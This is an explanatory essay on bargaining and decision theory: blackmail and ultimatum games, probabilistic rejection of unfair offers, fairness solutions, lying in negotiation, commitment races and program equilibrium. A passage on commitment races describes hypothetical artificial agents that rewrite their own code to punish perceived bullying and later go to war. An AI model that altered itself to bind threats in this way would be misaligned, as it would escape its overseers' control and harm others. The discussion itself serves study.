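The threatener in the blackmail game has a similar reason not to simulate its targets. Suppose it has bound itself to carry out any threat it makes. Simulating a target first saves it 11 if the target would refuse. If 90% of targets pay, simulation is worth at most 1.1 per target. If it costs more than that, the threatener threatens everyone without simulating them, and the 10% who refuse lose 100 each, although a simulation would have shown that they would refuse.

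Cheap simulation protects targets that always refuse, but it can expose those that refuse only some of the time. A target that refuses at random 78% of the time deters a threatener who can't predict each choice. In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, however, simulation reveals what the target will choose, so the threatener can limit its threats to cases where the target will pay. It gains 39 in 22% of cases, or about 8.6 on average, less the cost of simulating. The target, which lost nothing without simulation, now loses 8.8 on average. If each simulation costs 1, the target has to refuse at least 97.4% of the time to be safe again.

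Simulation can also make a threat credible when the target simulates the threatener. A threat is empty if the threatener can still change its mind. But if the threatener hands the decision to a program that always punishes refusal, and the target can read the program without effort, a target that reads it will see that the threat is real and give in. Kovařík and colleagues show that if simulating itself adds to the first player's payoff, so that this player always does it, the simulated player is in effect committing first. In one of their games, the player who can simulate gets 2 and the other gets 1 when no simulation takes place. These payoffs are reversed when the first player always simulates. A target in this position would do better if it were known to be unable to read the program.

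*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a known result that when players can read each other's programs, those programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. In the ultimatum game, this includes every split of the $10. DiGiovanni notes that causal decision theorists can use such programs too, because one program reading another is ordinary causation. Lin and colleagues had language models write and revise programs that respond to each other's code, but tested the programs on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, in which nobody makes threats.

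Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who has simulated the other always makes its best reply, and they acknowledge that this limits their results. Their model doesn't cover a threatener who reads a target's refusal policy and then does the harm anyway to punish the target for having it.

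## Responding to unfair offers: where to set the threshold

A responder who refuses an unfair offer loses only the money offered, so responders can refuse more readily than targets of blackmail can. They still have to decide how low an offer must be before they refuse it, and whether to refuse such offers every time.

### Three rules for the $10 game

Suppose the responder thinks $5 is a fair share. The proposer knows the responder's rule and believes the responder will keep to it, whether because of a contract, a reputation or a decision theory.

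A responder who accepts anything gets $1, because the proposer has no reason to offer more.

A responder who rejects everything below $5 does much better against a proposer who only wants money, since that proposer offers $5. But this rule can fail when the proposer also has firm views about fairness. Suppose the proposer sincerely believes that the responder's fair share is $4.99, and has resolved never to give more than is fair to avoid being taken advantage of. The proposer offers $4.99, the responder rejects it, and they lose $10 between them over a one-cent disagreement. Yudkowsky rejects fixed minimums for this reason.

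His alternative is to reject low offers only some of the time. If the proposer offers q dollars and the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 10 − q. A fair offer would have left the proposer with $5. The responder can therefore remove any profit from a low offer by accepting it with a probability p for which

p × (10 − q) = 5, or p = 5/(10 − q).

For an offer of $4, this is 5/6. The proposer then gets $6 five times in six and nothing otherwise, which averages $5. But a proposer who averages $5 either way has no reason to choose the fair offer, so the responder should accept slightly less often than this. Yudkowsky does it by raising the fraction to a power just above 1:

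p = (5/(10 − q))^1.01.

The responder always accepts $5 or more. The table shows the average results for lower offers.

| Offer | Chance the responder accepts | Proposer's average gain | Responder's average gain | Average loss to rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83.2% | $4.99 | $3.33 | $1.68 |
| $3 | 71.2% | $4.98 | $2.14 | $2.88 |
| $2 | 62.2% | $4.98 | $1.24 | $3.78 |
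| $1 | 55.2% | $4.97 | $0.55 | $4.48 |

The proposer loses, on average, a little under a cent for each dollar taken off the offer, so $5 is the best offer for anyone who cares only about money. The responder bears nearly all the cost of the rejections, but still averages $3.33 from a proposer who insists on offering $4, whereas a fixed minimum of $5 would earn nothing. A one-cent disagreement rarely prevents a deal, because the responder rejects $4.99 only about once in 500 games.

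A higher exponent discourages low offers more strongly but wastes more money when the proposer has made an honest mistake. With an exponent of 2, the responder accepts an offer of $4 about 69% of the time, so the proposer averages $4.17. The responder accepts an offer of $1 about 31% of the time, so the proposer averages $2.78.

A proposer cannot tell from one game whether the responder is choosing at random. A responder might promise to reject some offers of $4 and then accept them all. A long public record would reveal the deception, since a responder who followed the rule would accept 20 offers of $4 in a row only about 2.5% of the time.

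### How the idea developed

Yudkowsky's first version, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), does not involve chance. It uses four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose Ann and Ben play it and can read each other's computer code. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Ben might offer to cooperate in every round but one, in which he would betray Ann, giving him 14 points and her 9. Ann would get one point more by accepting than if they never cooperated, but if Ben can see that she would accept, he has no reason to offer her 12.

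Now suppose Ben honestly thinks that 13 for himself and 11 for Ann is fair. Yudkowsky says Ann should refuse this deal too, but can accept one that gives Ben 11 and herself 10. Ben then gets less than the 12 he would have got by agreeing with her, so he gains nothing from a self-serving idea of fairness. Ben can likewise accept this deal because Ann gets less than the 11 he considers fair for her. Both still do better than the 8 each would get without a deal.

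In the 2013 version, each player lists bargains that become gradually less fair to that player and slightly worse for the other, and the two look for a bargain on both lists. The ultimatum game has no such bargains, because the players either divide the whole $10 or get nothing. In 2016, Yudkowsky added random rejection, which creates them on average. By 2017, *Cooperative Oracles* had a more formal treatment, in which each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that do not leave the player feeling exploited.

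In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a version with no penalty, in which each player receives the share the other thinks they deserve. If Ann and Ben each think they deserve $6 of $10, each gets $4 and $2 goes to waste. Each player's claim affects only the other's share, so neither gains or loses by claiming more. As another commenter pointed out, this means a slightly spiteful player could reduce the other's share without losing anything. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives even a spiteful player some reason to be fair.

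### Giving in to threats most of the time

A target can use the same method to decide how often to give in to a threat. In the game of Chicken, Ann and Ben drive toward each other. If both swerve, neither gains anything. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 5. If neither swerves, they crash and each loses 100. Suppose they both think it fair to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 2 on average.

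Ben instead commits to driving straight on. If Ann swerves with probability s, he gets

5s − 100(1 − s),

which is less than 2 as long as s is below about 97.1%. Ann can therefore swerve 97% of the time and still leave Ben with only 1.85, so he would have done better to accept the coin toss. She loses 3.97 on average. If she never swerved, she would deter Ben just as well, but she would lose 100 if he drove at her anyway.

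Ann can give in this often only because a crash is so bad for Ben. In the blackmail game, carrying out the threat hurts the threatener much less, so the target can safely give in only 22% of the time.

Ann also needs to know how bad a crash would be for Ben. If he loses 50 instead of 100 in a crash, he averages 3.35 when she swerves 97% of the time, so he gains by committing.

### When the responder knows less

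A target who knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs cannot calculate a safe rate of giving in, so the cautious policy is never to give in. A target with partial knowledge can use the least favorable payoffs that seem plausible. A responder facing an unfair offer can do the same. Suppose the proposer offers $4 from a sum that might be $10 or $12. If the sum is $10, the proposer would keep $6 where $5 is fair, so the responder can accept just under 83% of the time and still discourage low offers. If it is $12, the proposer would keep $8 where $6 is fair, and the limit falls to 75%. To discourage low offers in both cases, the responder has to accept less than 75% of the time, which is harsher than necessary if the sum is $10.

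According to the 2013 post, a penalty does no good if the other side can get the same deal from someone else. If a proposer whose offer of $4 fails can try it on one more responder, at least one of the two accepts about 97% of the time. The proposer then averages $5.83, so the low offer is worthwhile. To prevent this, each responder would have to accept less than about 59% of the time. If the proposer can keep trying at no cost, the low offer eventually succeeds unless every responder rejects it every time.

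Some responders may also be softer than others. Yudkowsky considers a responder who accepts $3 with a probability of 70%, so that a proposer who offers it averages $4.90. Other responders, whom he calls doves, accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer $6.30. If the proposer cannot tell them apart and a fraction s of them are doves, offering $3 brings in

4.90 + 1.40s

on average. This is more than $5 when s is greater than 1/14, or about 7%. Proposers then do best to offer everybody $3, and the firmer responders suffer for the doves' softness.

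With the 1.01 formula, far fewer doves are enough to make a low offer profitable. A proposer who offers $3 is only 1.7 cents worse off than one who offers $5, so anything more than about one dove in 78 responders is enough. Firmer responders can compensate by rejecting low offers more often. If a fifth of responders are doves, the rest have to keep their acceptance rate for $3 offers below about 67%, instead of 71%. If half are doves, the limit falls to about 53%. Once doves make up more than about 79% of responders, the proposer profits from offering $3 even if everyone else always rejects it.

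Two people also lose money when they honestly disagree about what is fair. If a proposer keeps offering $4 to a responder who thinks $5 is fair, they lose $1.68 per game between them. They would save money by settling on a common standard, but a responder who lowers the standard after each disagreement gives proposers a reason to keep disagreeing. If two sides differ this much on each of five terms, and rejecting any one term ends the talks, they reach a deal only about 40% of the time. The responder can avoid this by judging the package as a whole.

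### How people respond to low offers

People reject low offers more often than high ones, though not at the rates in the formula. Yudkowsky reports acceptance rates from one experiment, and approximate rates read from a graph for people who scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test. That test uses problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

| Offer | Formula | All responders | Proposer's average gain | High scorers | Proposer's average gain |
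| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 | 99% | $4.95 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 | 92% | $5.52 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 | 51% | $3.57 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 | 33% | $2.64 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 | 26% | $2.34 |

Against responders in general, a proposer earns the most on average by offering $5, but only 6 cents more than by offering $4. Against the high scorers, the best offer is $4, which they accept so often that the proposer earns 57 cents more than by offering $5. In both groups, offering $3 or less costs the proposer well over a dollar. Proposers seem to have some sense of this, since 85% of them offer at least $4.

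People are much harsher than the formula on offers of $3 and below. Yudkowsky suggests that responders may be leaving proposers with roughly the amount they were offered themselves, which fits the figures for $2 and $3 fairly well. He adds that this harshness could make sense where there are many doves. If firm responders accept $3 only 45% of the time, doves must make up about 59% of the population before that offer earns the proposer more than a fair one. But the rates alone can't show whether responders have any such purpose, because someone who simply gets angrier as the offer gets lower would produce much the same figures.

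Yudkowsky also cites *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003), by the economists Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher, which found that responders were far more likely to accept $2 when they knew the rules stopped the proposer from offering more. If people rejected low offers only because they disliked ending up with less than the other player, the proposer's options would make no difference. Someone who refuses low offers to encourage better ones should also accept the $2 in this case, because rejecting the best offer a person can make does nothing to improve later ones. Yudkowsky compares such an offer to a poor harvest, which no farmer would refuse to gather on grounds of fairness.

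This leniency is safe only if the proposer did not arrange the limit. Otherwise, a proposer could easily get $8 by making themselves unable to offer more than $2.

### Choosing the fair share

So far $5 has served as the fair share without much argument. But the formula works with any benchmark. A responder who replaced the 5 in it with a 1 could use it to hold out for $9, so the standard of fairness has to come from somewhere else.

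Yudkowsky suggests the Shapley value, which is the amount a player adds by joining a project, averaged over every order in which the players could join. In the $10 game, the first player to join adds nothing and the second adds $10, so each player's value is $5. The cash is not always split evenly. If the responder has to spend $2 of their own to make the game possible, the real gain is $8, and the responder should get $6 to come out $4 ahead.

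The fair share is less clear when one player can hurt the other. John Nash proposed an answer in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). In his theory, each player names a threat to carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats set the disagreement point, and when the players can pay each other in money, they split the gains from agreement equally.

Suppose two players are dividing $10, and one can spend $1 to make the other lose $4. If they fail to agree, the player with the threat ends up at −$1 and the other at −$4. Agreeing leaves them $15 better off in total. Nash's division gives each player half of that gain, so the player with the threat gets $6.50 and the other gets $3.50. If the same $1 could do $8 of damage, the split would be $8.50 to $1.50. The threat raises that player's share without being carried out, so a responder who treats Nash's division as fair gives everyone a reason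 to look for cheap ways to do harm. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, a forum post, describes a family of solutions that reward threats in this way, in which each side tries to maximize its own payoff minus the other side's.

The Shapley value does not necessarily avoid the problem, because it depends on what each player could get alone. If the threatened player is counted as getting −$4 alone, since the other might do the damage, then the threatening player adds nothing by arriving first and $14 by arriving second. The threatening player's share is the average, $7, which is more than under Nash's theory because the calculation ignores the $1 it costs to do the damage. If the threat is left out, each player gets $5 again. People who agree to use the Shapley value can therefore still disagree about whether threats should count.

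The series of posts that includes *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions* went on to propose the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which removes most of the reward for threats. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

1. Imagine that one player moves first and the other then replies purely in their own interest, never doing harm just to hurt the first.
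2. The first player chooses a move and pays the second just enough to reply in the way that is best for the two of them combined. The first player keeps what is left.
3. If another pair of moves would give them more in total, they switch to it, and the second player takes the extra.
4. Repeat with the roles reversed, and give each player the average of their two results.

In the $10 game, whoever moves first can claim nearly the whole sum, so each player averages $5. Being able to do $4 of damage does not change this, because the damage lowers the total to be shared by at least as much as it lowers what the other player would get by refusing.

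In the blackmail game, making and carrying out the threat costs the threatener 11 and the target 100, so under Nash's theory the target should pay 44.5 to avoid it. But if the threatener can only choose between doing the harm and not doing it, under the ROSE value the target should pay nothing, because a threatener acting in its own interest would leave the target alone.

The ROSE value is less effective against conditional threats. Suppose the threatener can commit to doing the harm unless it receives 40. Moving first is worth 39 to it and moving second is worth nothing, so its ROSE value is the average, 19.5. This is half of what it would gain if the target simply paid, so blackmail remains worthwhile. But threatening something worse does not increase the payment. If the harm were 1,000 and the demand still 40, the threatener's ROSE value would stay at 19.5, while the payment under Nash's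 theory would rise to 494.5.

There can also be several ROSE solutions when the players can't transfer money or something equivalent. Two players who accept the theory may then favor different solutions and need another way to choose between them.

### Armstrong's impossibility result

All these standards require the players to know how much each outcome is worth to each of them. If they have to rely on what they tell each other, somebody can gain by lying. Armstrong gave a short proof of this in *In the Pareto world liars prosper* for any bargaining procedure that meets two conditions. The procedure must be Pareto optimal, meaning that it never chooses an outcome if another would be better for one player and no worse for the other. It must also treat the players alike when their situations are mirror images.

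Suppose Ann and Ben have five options, and the procedure can also choose between them by lottery. The table gives the value of each option to Ann and then to Ben in two cases. It then gives a set of reports that they might make in either case.

| Option | True values, case 1 | True values, case 2 | Reported values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95, 0.4 |
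| C | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| D | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| E | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If Ann and Ben are both honest, the procedure has to choose B in case 1, where each gets 0.95, and E in case 2, where each gets 0.55. But Ben can produce the reported values in case 1 by understating what B is worth to him, and Ann can produce the same reports in case 2 by overstating what B and D are worth to her. The procedure's choice depends only on the reports, so it has to treat the two lies identically.

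Given those reports, Pareto optimality leaves only A, B, C, a lottery between A and B, or a lottery between B and C, and one of the two lies succeeds whichever of these the procedure chooses. If the procedure gives A any chance, Ben's lie succeeds in case 1, because A is worth 1 to him and B is really worth 0.95, so he averages more than the 0.95 he would get by being honest. If it gives A no chance, Ann's lie succeeds in case 2, because B is really worth 0.6 to her and C is worth 1, and both are better than 0.55.

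Tossing a coin and letting the winner choose removes the incentive to lie, but it isn't Pareto optimal. In case 1, Ann would choose C and Ben would choose A, so each would average 0.5 when they could both have had 0.95. (The ROSE solutions always give both players at least as much as this coin toss.)

The proof shows only that lying pays in some situation, perhaps by very little. But *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that under several standard bargaining solutions, including one of Nash's, a liar who knows the other player's preferences can obtain any available outcome that leaves the other player even slightly better off than no deal. The liar does this by claiming to prefer no deal to every other outcome. If both players try this, they usually end up with no deal.

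Abandoning Pareto optimality is not enough to prevent this. In *Lying in negotiations a maximally bad problem*, Armstrong concluded that the only procedures that resist lying seem to be variants of the coin toss, which give up most of the gains from trade. He also suggested investigating what the other side really wants, hiding one's own preferences, or dealing with many people at once so that no single false story suits them all.

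According to the page on the ultimatum game, Yudkowsky proposed his approach in response to Armstrong's proof. The approach sacrifices some money so that nobody gains by exaggerating their fair share. In the $10 game this works because both players can see what the proposer would keep. In the used-car example, the seller values the car at $5,000 and the buyer at $8,000, so a price of $6,500 splits the gain evenly. If the seller claims that the car is worth $6,500 to him and the buyer believes it, $7,250 looks like an even split, so the buyer always accepts it and the seller makes $2,250 instead of $1,500. The rejection rule protects the buyer only if the buyer finds out what the car is really worth to the seller, perhaps by asking a dealer what he would pay for it.

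## When the other side commits first, and who gets the larger share

The rejection rule for the $10 game works with any benchmark, so it cannot by itself produce fair divisions. A responder who can commit to refusing $1 can also commit to refusing anything below $9, and the proposer can commit too.

### The symmetry problem

Suppose the responder decides that $9 is their fair share, which leaves $1 for the proposer. They accept an offer of q dollars with probability

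p = (1/(10 − q))^1.01.

They then accept $5 only about 19.7% of the time, so a proposer averages 98 cents by offering $5 and $1 by offering $9. A proposer who cares only about money therefore offers $9. The table shows what the responder gets from that proposer and from one who offers $5 whatever the responder does.

| Responder's rule | Proposer who only wants money | Proposer who always offers $5 |
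| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept anything | $1 | $5 |
| Probabilistic rejection, with $5 as the fair share | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse everything below $9 | $9 | $0 |
| Probabilistic rejection, with $9 as the fair share | $9 | $0.98 |

A responder who doesn't know which proposer they will meet gains by holding out for $9 instead of $5 if enough proposers give in. More than 55.6% must give in if the responder sets a fixed minimum, but only about half if the responder rejects low offers probabilistically, because the responder then still gets something from proposers who refuse. Probabilistic rejection therefore protects a responder from exploitation but also makes it slightly safer to exploit others.

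Yudkowsky describes how a logical decision theorist could come to demand $9. The responder looks for a policy that provably brings in $10, then for one that brings in $9, and finds that it can get $9 by rejecting every smaller offer. A proposer who reasons causally gives in and offers $9. If both players are logical decision theorists, each wants to fix its policy before the other does, but neither has an obvious way to go first. If a proposer gives in to a responder that has just rewritten itself to reject anything below $9, every responder has a reason to rewrite itself the same way. Yudkowsky calls this "precommitment warfare" and says that nobody has derived a formal solution.

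### What committing first is worth

*Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) studies players who commit in a fixed order, each knowing the earlier commitments. These commitments can be conditional, as when a kidnapper promises to free a hostage if the ransom arrives and threatens harm if it doesn't. The paper proves that in a two-player game with conditional commitments, committing first never leaves a player worse off than committing second.

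An unconditional commitment can hurt the player who makes it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to rock will lose to paper. But a player who can commit to "paper if you play rock, scissors if you play paper, rock if you play scissors" always wins.

Ann can do at least as well by committing before Ben as by committing after him. Suppose she would get a certain outcome by going second. If she goes first instead, she can promise to play her part in that outcome as long as Ben plays his, and threaten to do whatever hurts him most if he doesn't. Ben will go along unless he has a move that leaves him better off whatever Ann does. But if he had such a move, he would have committed to it when he went first, and the outcome would have been different.

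In the blackmail game, whichever side commits first gets its way, so each has every reason to want the first turn.

The result fails with three players. Suppose Ann and Ben are allies with identical interests, and Cara is an outsider. One outcome gives the allies 2 each and Cara 1, and another gives the allies 1 each and Cara 2. Ann can spoil the outcome Cara prefers, but Ben can't. If Ben commits first and Cara second, Cara can insist on her favorite outcome, and Ann has to accept 1 because she would otherwise get nothing. If Ann commits first and Ben last, Ann threatens to spoil that outcome, Cara gives way, and both allies get 2. Ben does better by going last because that lets his stronger ally go first.

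Harrenstein and colleagues assume that commitments are absolutely binding and that circumstances determine the order in which the players commit. The theorem explains why two bargainers would compete to commit first, but it doesn't predict who will succeed or what happens if both commit before seeing what the other has done.

### When both sides try to commit

Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) took up that last case. Two bargainers each try to commit to a demand, and then each privately learns how much they would lose by backing down. If the demands are incompatible and both would lose too much by backing down, they reach no deal, even if both are perfectly rational. Muthoo's bargainers always reached a deal because they knew from the start what each would lose by backing down.

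Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, each player can try to commit or wait, and an attempt to commit may fail. According to Chlaß and Miettinen's summary, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players try to commit to taking everything.

A simplified version with $10 shows why. Suppose each player can either wait or try to commit to demanding the whole sum, and each attempt succeeds with probability q. If only one player succeeds, that player gets the $10. If both succeed, neither gets anything. If neither succeeds, they split the money evenly.

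If the other player tries to commit, a player gets 5(1 − q²) on average by also trying and 5(1 − q) by waiting. If the other player waits, a player gets 5(1 + q) on average by trying and 5 by waiting. Trying is better in both cases, so both players try.

| Chance that an attempt holds | Chance of no deal | Average for each player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| 50% | 25% | $3.75 |
| 80% | 64% | $1.80 |
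| 95% | 90% | $0.49 |

If both had waited, each would have got $5. The more reliable their commitments are, the less they take home.

If committing costs even a little, it doesn't make sense for both players to commit to $5. A player who knows that the other has tried to commit to $5 gets $5 by waiting, whether or not the attempt holds, and avoids the cost of committing. Once one player waits, the other does best by claiming everything.

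### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo gave the rush to commit first its current name in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. The post concerns agents who judge acts only by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He called them bullies, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat unless they worry enough about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

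An agent goes second if it learns of the other's commitment before fixing its own, whichever of them acts earlier. Suppose a responder works out on Monday that the proposer will bind itself on Friday to offering $1. If the responder then decides to accept $1, it has let the proposer go first. An agent can therefore lose its advantage by thinking about the other side.

Kokotajlo worries that this pushes agents to commit before they know enough. As a group, they would benefit from learning more about the world and each other first, but each gains by committing early. In his example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and become locked in a war.

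The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both reasonable accounts of fairness, and they often agree. The Nash solution picks the division with the highest product of the two players' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the most each could get. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $10, but Ben cannot receive more than $6. The Nash solution still gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ann $6.25 and Ben $3.75, which is 62.5% of Ann's $10 maximum and 62.5% of Ben's $6 maximum. If Ann has committed to refusing less than $6.25 and Ben to refusing less than $5, they lose the whole $10 because their demands exceed it by $1.25, and each thinks the other's demand is unfair.

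Kokotajlo considers the objection that damaging fights and surrender to threats are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an artificial agent could bind itself much more drastically than a person can, by changing its own code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. It might also have less reason to care about its reputation. He said he held these claims weakly, though according to a later note on the post, they have held up so far.

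A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argues that agents have no real need to hurry. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent must decide before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for anyone else to simulate. Neither deadline is urgent, so the agent can think for as long as it needs and then look. This deals with the danger of hasty commitments. But if both agents finish thinking before they look, they still commit without seeing each other's decision. Ann and Ben could each spend years studying fairness and reach different solutions.

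### Programs that read each other

Players could get around not knowing each other's commitments by making each commitment depend on the other, but such conditional commitments can contradict each other. If Ann has promised to wear the same color as Ben, and Ben has promised to wear a different color from Ann, no choice of clothes keeps both promises. Harrenstein and colleagues avoid this by having the players commit in order.

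Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) avoids it by having each player hand over a computer program that can read the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, define a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise betrays. Both then cooperate, and a player who switched to any other program would be betrayed.

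Exact copying fails if a single character differs. Duclaux and colleagues describe a sturdier program that cooperates if it can find a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the permitted length is great enough, two of these programs find the proof and cooperate, even though they may seem stuck waiting for each other.

The same method can enforce any split of the $10. Suppose the proposer submits a program that offers $3 if the responder submits a particular matching program, and nothing otherwise. The responder's program accepts $3 from its counterpart and refuses everything else. Neither player can gain by switching, because any other program would end the deal. The same would be true with $5 or $9 in place of $3. Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind for two-player games in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). Even much simpler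 commitments don't settle the split. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, work by Ludovic Renou and others in 2009 showed that when commitments are certain, free and permanent, every equilibrium of the original game remains a possible outcome.

Having many possible agreements does little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and can aim for it. In the $10 game, each dollar one player gains is a dollar the other loses. If the proposer submits the program for a deal that gives the responder $3, and the responder submits the one for $6, both players get nothing even though each program reads the other correctly.

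### Giving in only half the time

Yudkowsky's answer is to make sure that demanding more than a fair share earns nothing extra. If a proposer who thinks $5 is fair meets a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9, the proposer should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. The robot then averages no more than $4.95, so nobody gains by building it. Here the proposer, rather than the responder, applies the rejection rule.

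He also suggests offering $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. Offering $9 at a 50% rate has an advantage over a 55% rate if the responder claims to refuse anything below $9 but would secretly take $1. That responder would average $5.40 at 55%, which is more than its fair share, and exactly $5 at 50%.

A proposer who gives in to the robot only half the time loses little, earning 50 cents a game instead of the $1 it would earn by always giving in. Suppose that a proposer who always gave in would meet only robots, and that each robot deterred is replaced by a responder who accepts an even split. Giving in half the time then earns more if it deters more than one robot in nine. A target of blackmail, by contrast, has to prevent more than 60% of threats before refusing is worthwhile.

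Yudkowsky limits this advice to robots that somebody designed, since a field doesn't produce less for people who accept a poor harvest. The principle is to ignore commitments that somebody made to exploit people who would yield to them.

That principle is hard to apply to a stranger. The proposer has to know why the robot has its rule, and somebody who built the robot for exploitation has good reason to make it look like a feature of the environment. The principle also causes trouble when the two sides sincerely disagree about what is fair. A responder who believes that $9 is fair can call the proposer's firmness about $5 the exploitative commitment and apply the same principle in return. If the proposer always offers $5 and the responder uses the probabilistic rule with a $9 benchmark, they average 98 cents each and together waste about $8.

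Yudkowsky would reply that neither side profits from such a disagreement, so each may as well adopt the standard the other is likely to hold. He admits he has not derived this notion of fairness from any basic principle of decision-making. His rule removes the reward for greed, which should help when people choose their standards in order to profit.

### Refusing to look

A player can also avoid giving way by not finding out what the other side has demanded. A responder who visibly cannot read the proposer's demand cannot adjust to it, so the proposer gains nothing by moving first. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) tested whether people would use this tactic.

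His 254 participants at the University of Copenhagen played in pairs for 100 points. The first player demanded a number of points, and then the second player did too. If the two demands added up to 100 or less, both players got what they had demanded. Otherwise, they got nothing. In the main version, the second player could commit beforehand to not seeing the first player's demand, and the first player learned of this choice before making the demand. Everybody played 15 rounds.

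In the early rounds, more than 60% of second players chose to look. By the end, fewer than 15% did. When the second player had chosen not to look, the first player demanded exactly 50 about 90% of the time, and the second player earned 46.3 points on average. Second players who looked faced an average demand of 63.3 and earned about 31. First players earned around 46 points either way, because the pairs failed to agree in 24% of games when the second player looked and in only 7% when they didn't. First players showed no sign of resenting the tactic. Only five of the 382 who faced a partner who hadn't looked demanded more than half.

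In another version, the first player could not see whether the second had chosen to look. Demands stayed at about 60, and second players who didn't look earned 21.4 points, compared with 33.7 for those who did. Choosing not to look works as a commitment only if the other side knows about it before making its demand.

Poulsen's players also had an obvious number to settle on, which was 50. When the second player does not look at the first player's demand, any two demands that add up to 100 are in equilibrium, including 80 and 20. Not looking removed the first player's advantage, and the appeal of an even split then led the players to 50 each. If Ann and Ben refused to look at each other's demands but held different theories of fairness, they would still clash.

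An agent that can keep to a policy does not need to avoid the information, because it can read the demand for $9 and still give in only half the time, as it had planned.

### The price of not responding

Martín Soto argued in 2024 that none of these answers avoids a trade-off. An agent that responds to what it learns about others can still reach a deal when the other side cannot back down. But if others can predict that it will respond this way, they have a reason to make themselves unable to back down. An agent that does not respond removes that reason, but it loses the deal whenever the other side could not have backed down anyway.

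The best balance depends on what the agent believes about the others it will meet. A proposer who expects to deter fewer than one robot in nine, for example, should give in every time. Two careful proposers could do the same calculation with different beliefs and adopt opposite policies, and the one with the wrong beliefs might not find out until it had committed.

Deciding later which information to respond to doesn't help an agent. If that decision depends on what the agent learns, others can exploit the agent by choosing what it sees. If it doesn't, the agent has already fixed its policy without the information.

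Greater intelligence helps both sides coordinate, but it also helps each find new ways to take a little more. For example, an agent that punishes unfair demands just enough to make them unprofitable may meet one that punishes any standard of fairness too far from its own. Some people still expect sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way around these problems, which Soto compares to expecting a better Go player to find it easier to beat a copy of itself.

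Soto accepts that real agents have tendencies that others can learn about, so some policies will do well in practice. But he argues that no single rule works for every set of beliefs. Yudkowsky's rule is a good bet where most greedy demands are attempts to profit from people who yield, but a poor one where most would be made even if no one yielded.

### Whether blackmail is different

A blackmail target has a stronger claim to be just defending itself than a player in the $10 game does. By refusing, the target only keeps what it had before the demand, whereas neither player owned the $10 before the game.

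*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a forum post, quotes Yudkowsky comparing a rational agent with a rock. He argues that an agent should do at least as well as a rock, since it can always behave like one, unless somebody is willing to accept a loss to punish it for how it makes decisions. He says an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. In the blackmail game, a rock gets 0, the best result a target can hope for, because nobody blackmails something that can't pay. But a rock can't accept an offer, so in the $10 game it gets nothing, the worst result. The responder has to be willing to accept something, and the comparison with a rock doesn't show how much.

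Refusing blackmail also differs from demanding $9 of every $10 in what happens if everyone does it. If everybody refuses to pay blackmailers and everybody knows it, nobody gains by making threats, and they all keep what they had. If everybody demands $9, nobody gets a deal. A minimum of $5 passes this test too, and it is the highest minimum that both players can hold and still make a deal. This is a reason to prefer $5 to $9 regardless of who commits first. The test is less helpful when the players' situations differ. Ann could propose that everybody follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Ben that everybody follow the Nash solution, and either rule would work if they both adopted it.

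A target that insists on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the threat, can still lose a commitment race. A threatener that has already bound itself will do the harm if it isn't paid, however reasonable the target's position is. The target isn't favored when both sides are programs that can read each other, either. In one equilibrium, the threatener will do the harm unless paid, and the target pays. In another, the threatener makes no threat, and the target would always refuse. The target's advantage is that other people can easily recognize and share its position. That advantage shrinks when the two sides disagree about the baseline, as employers and strikers often do.

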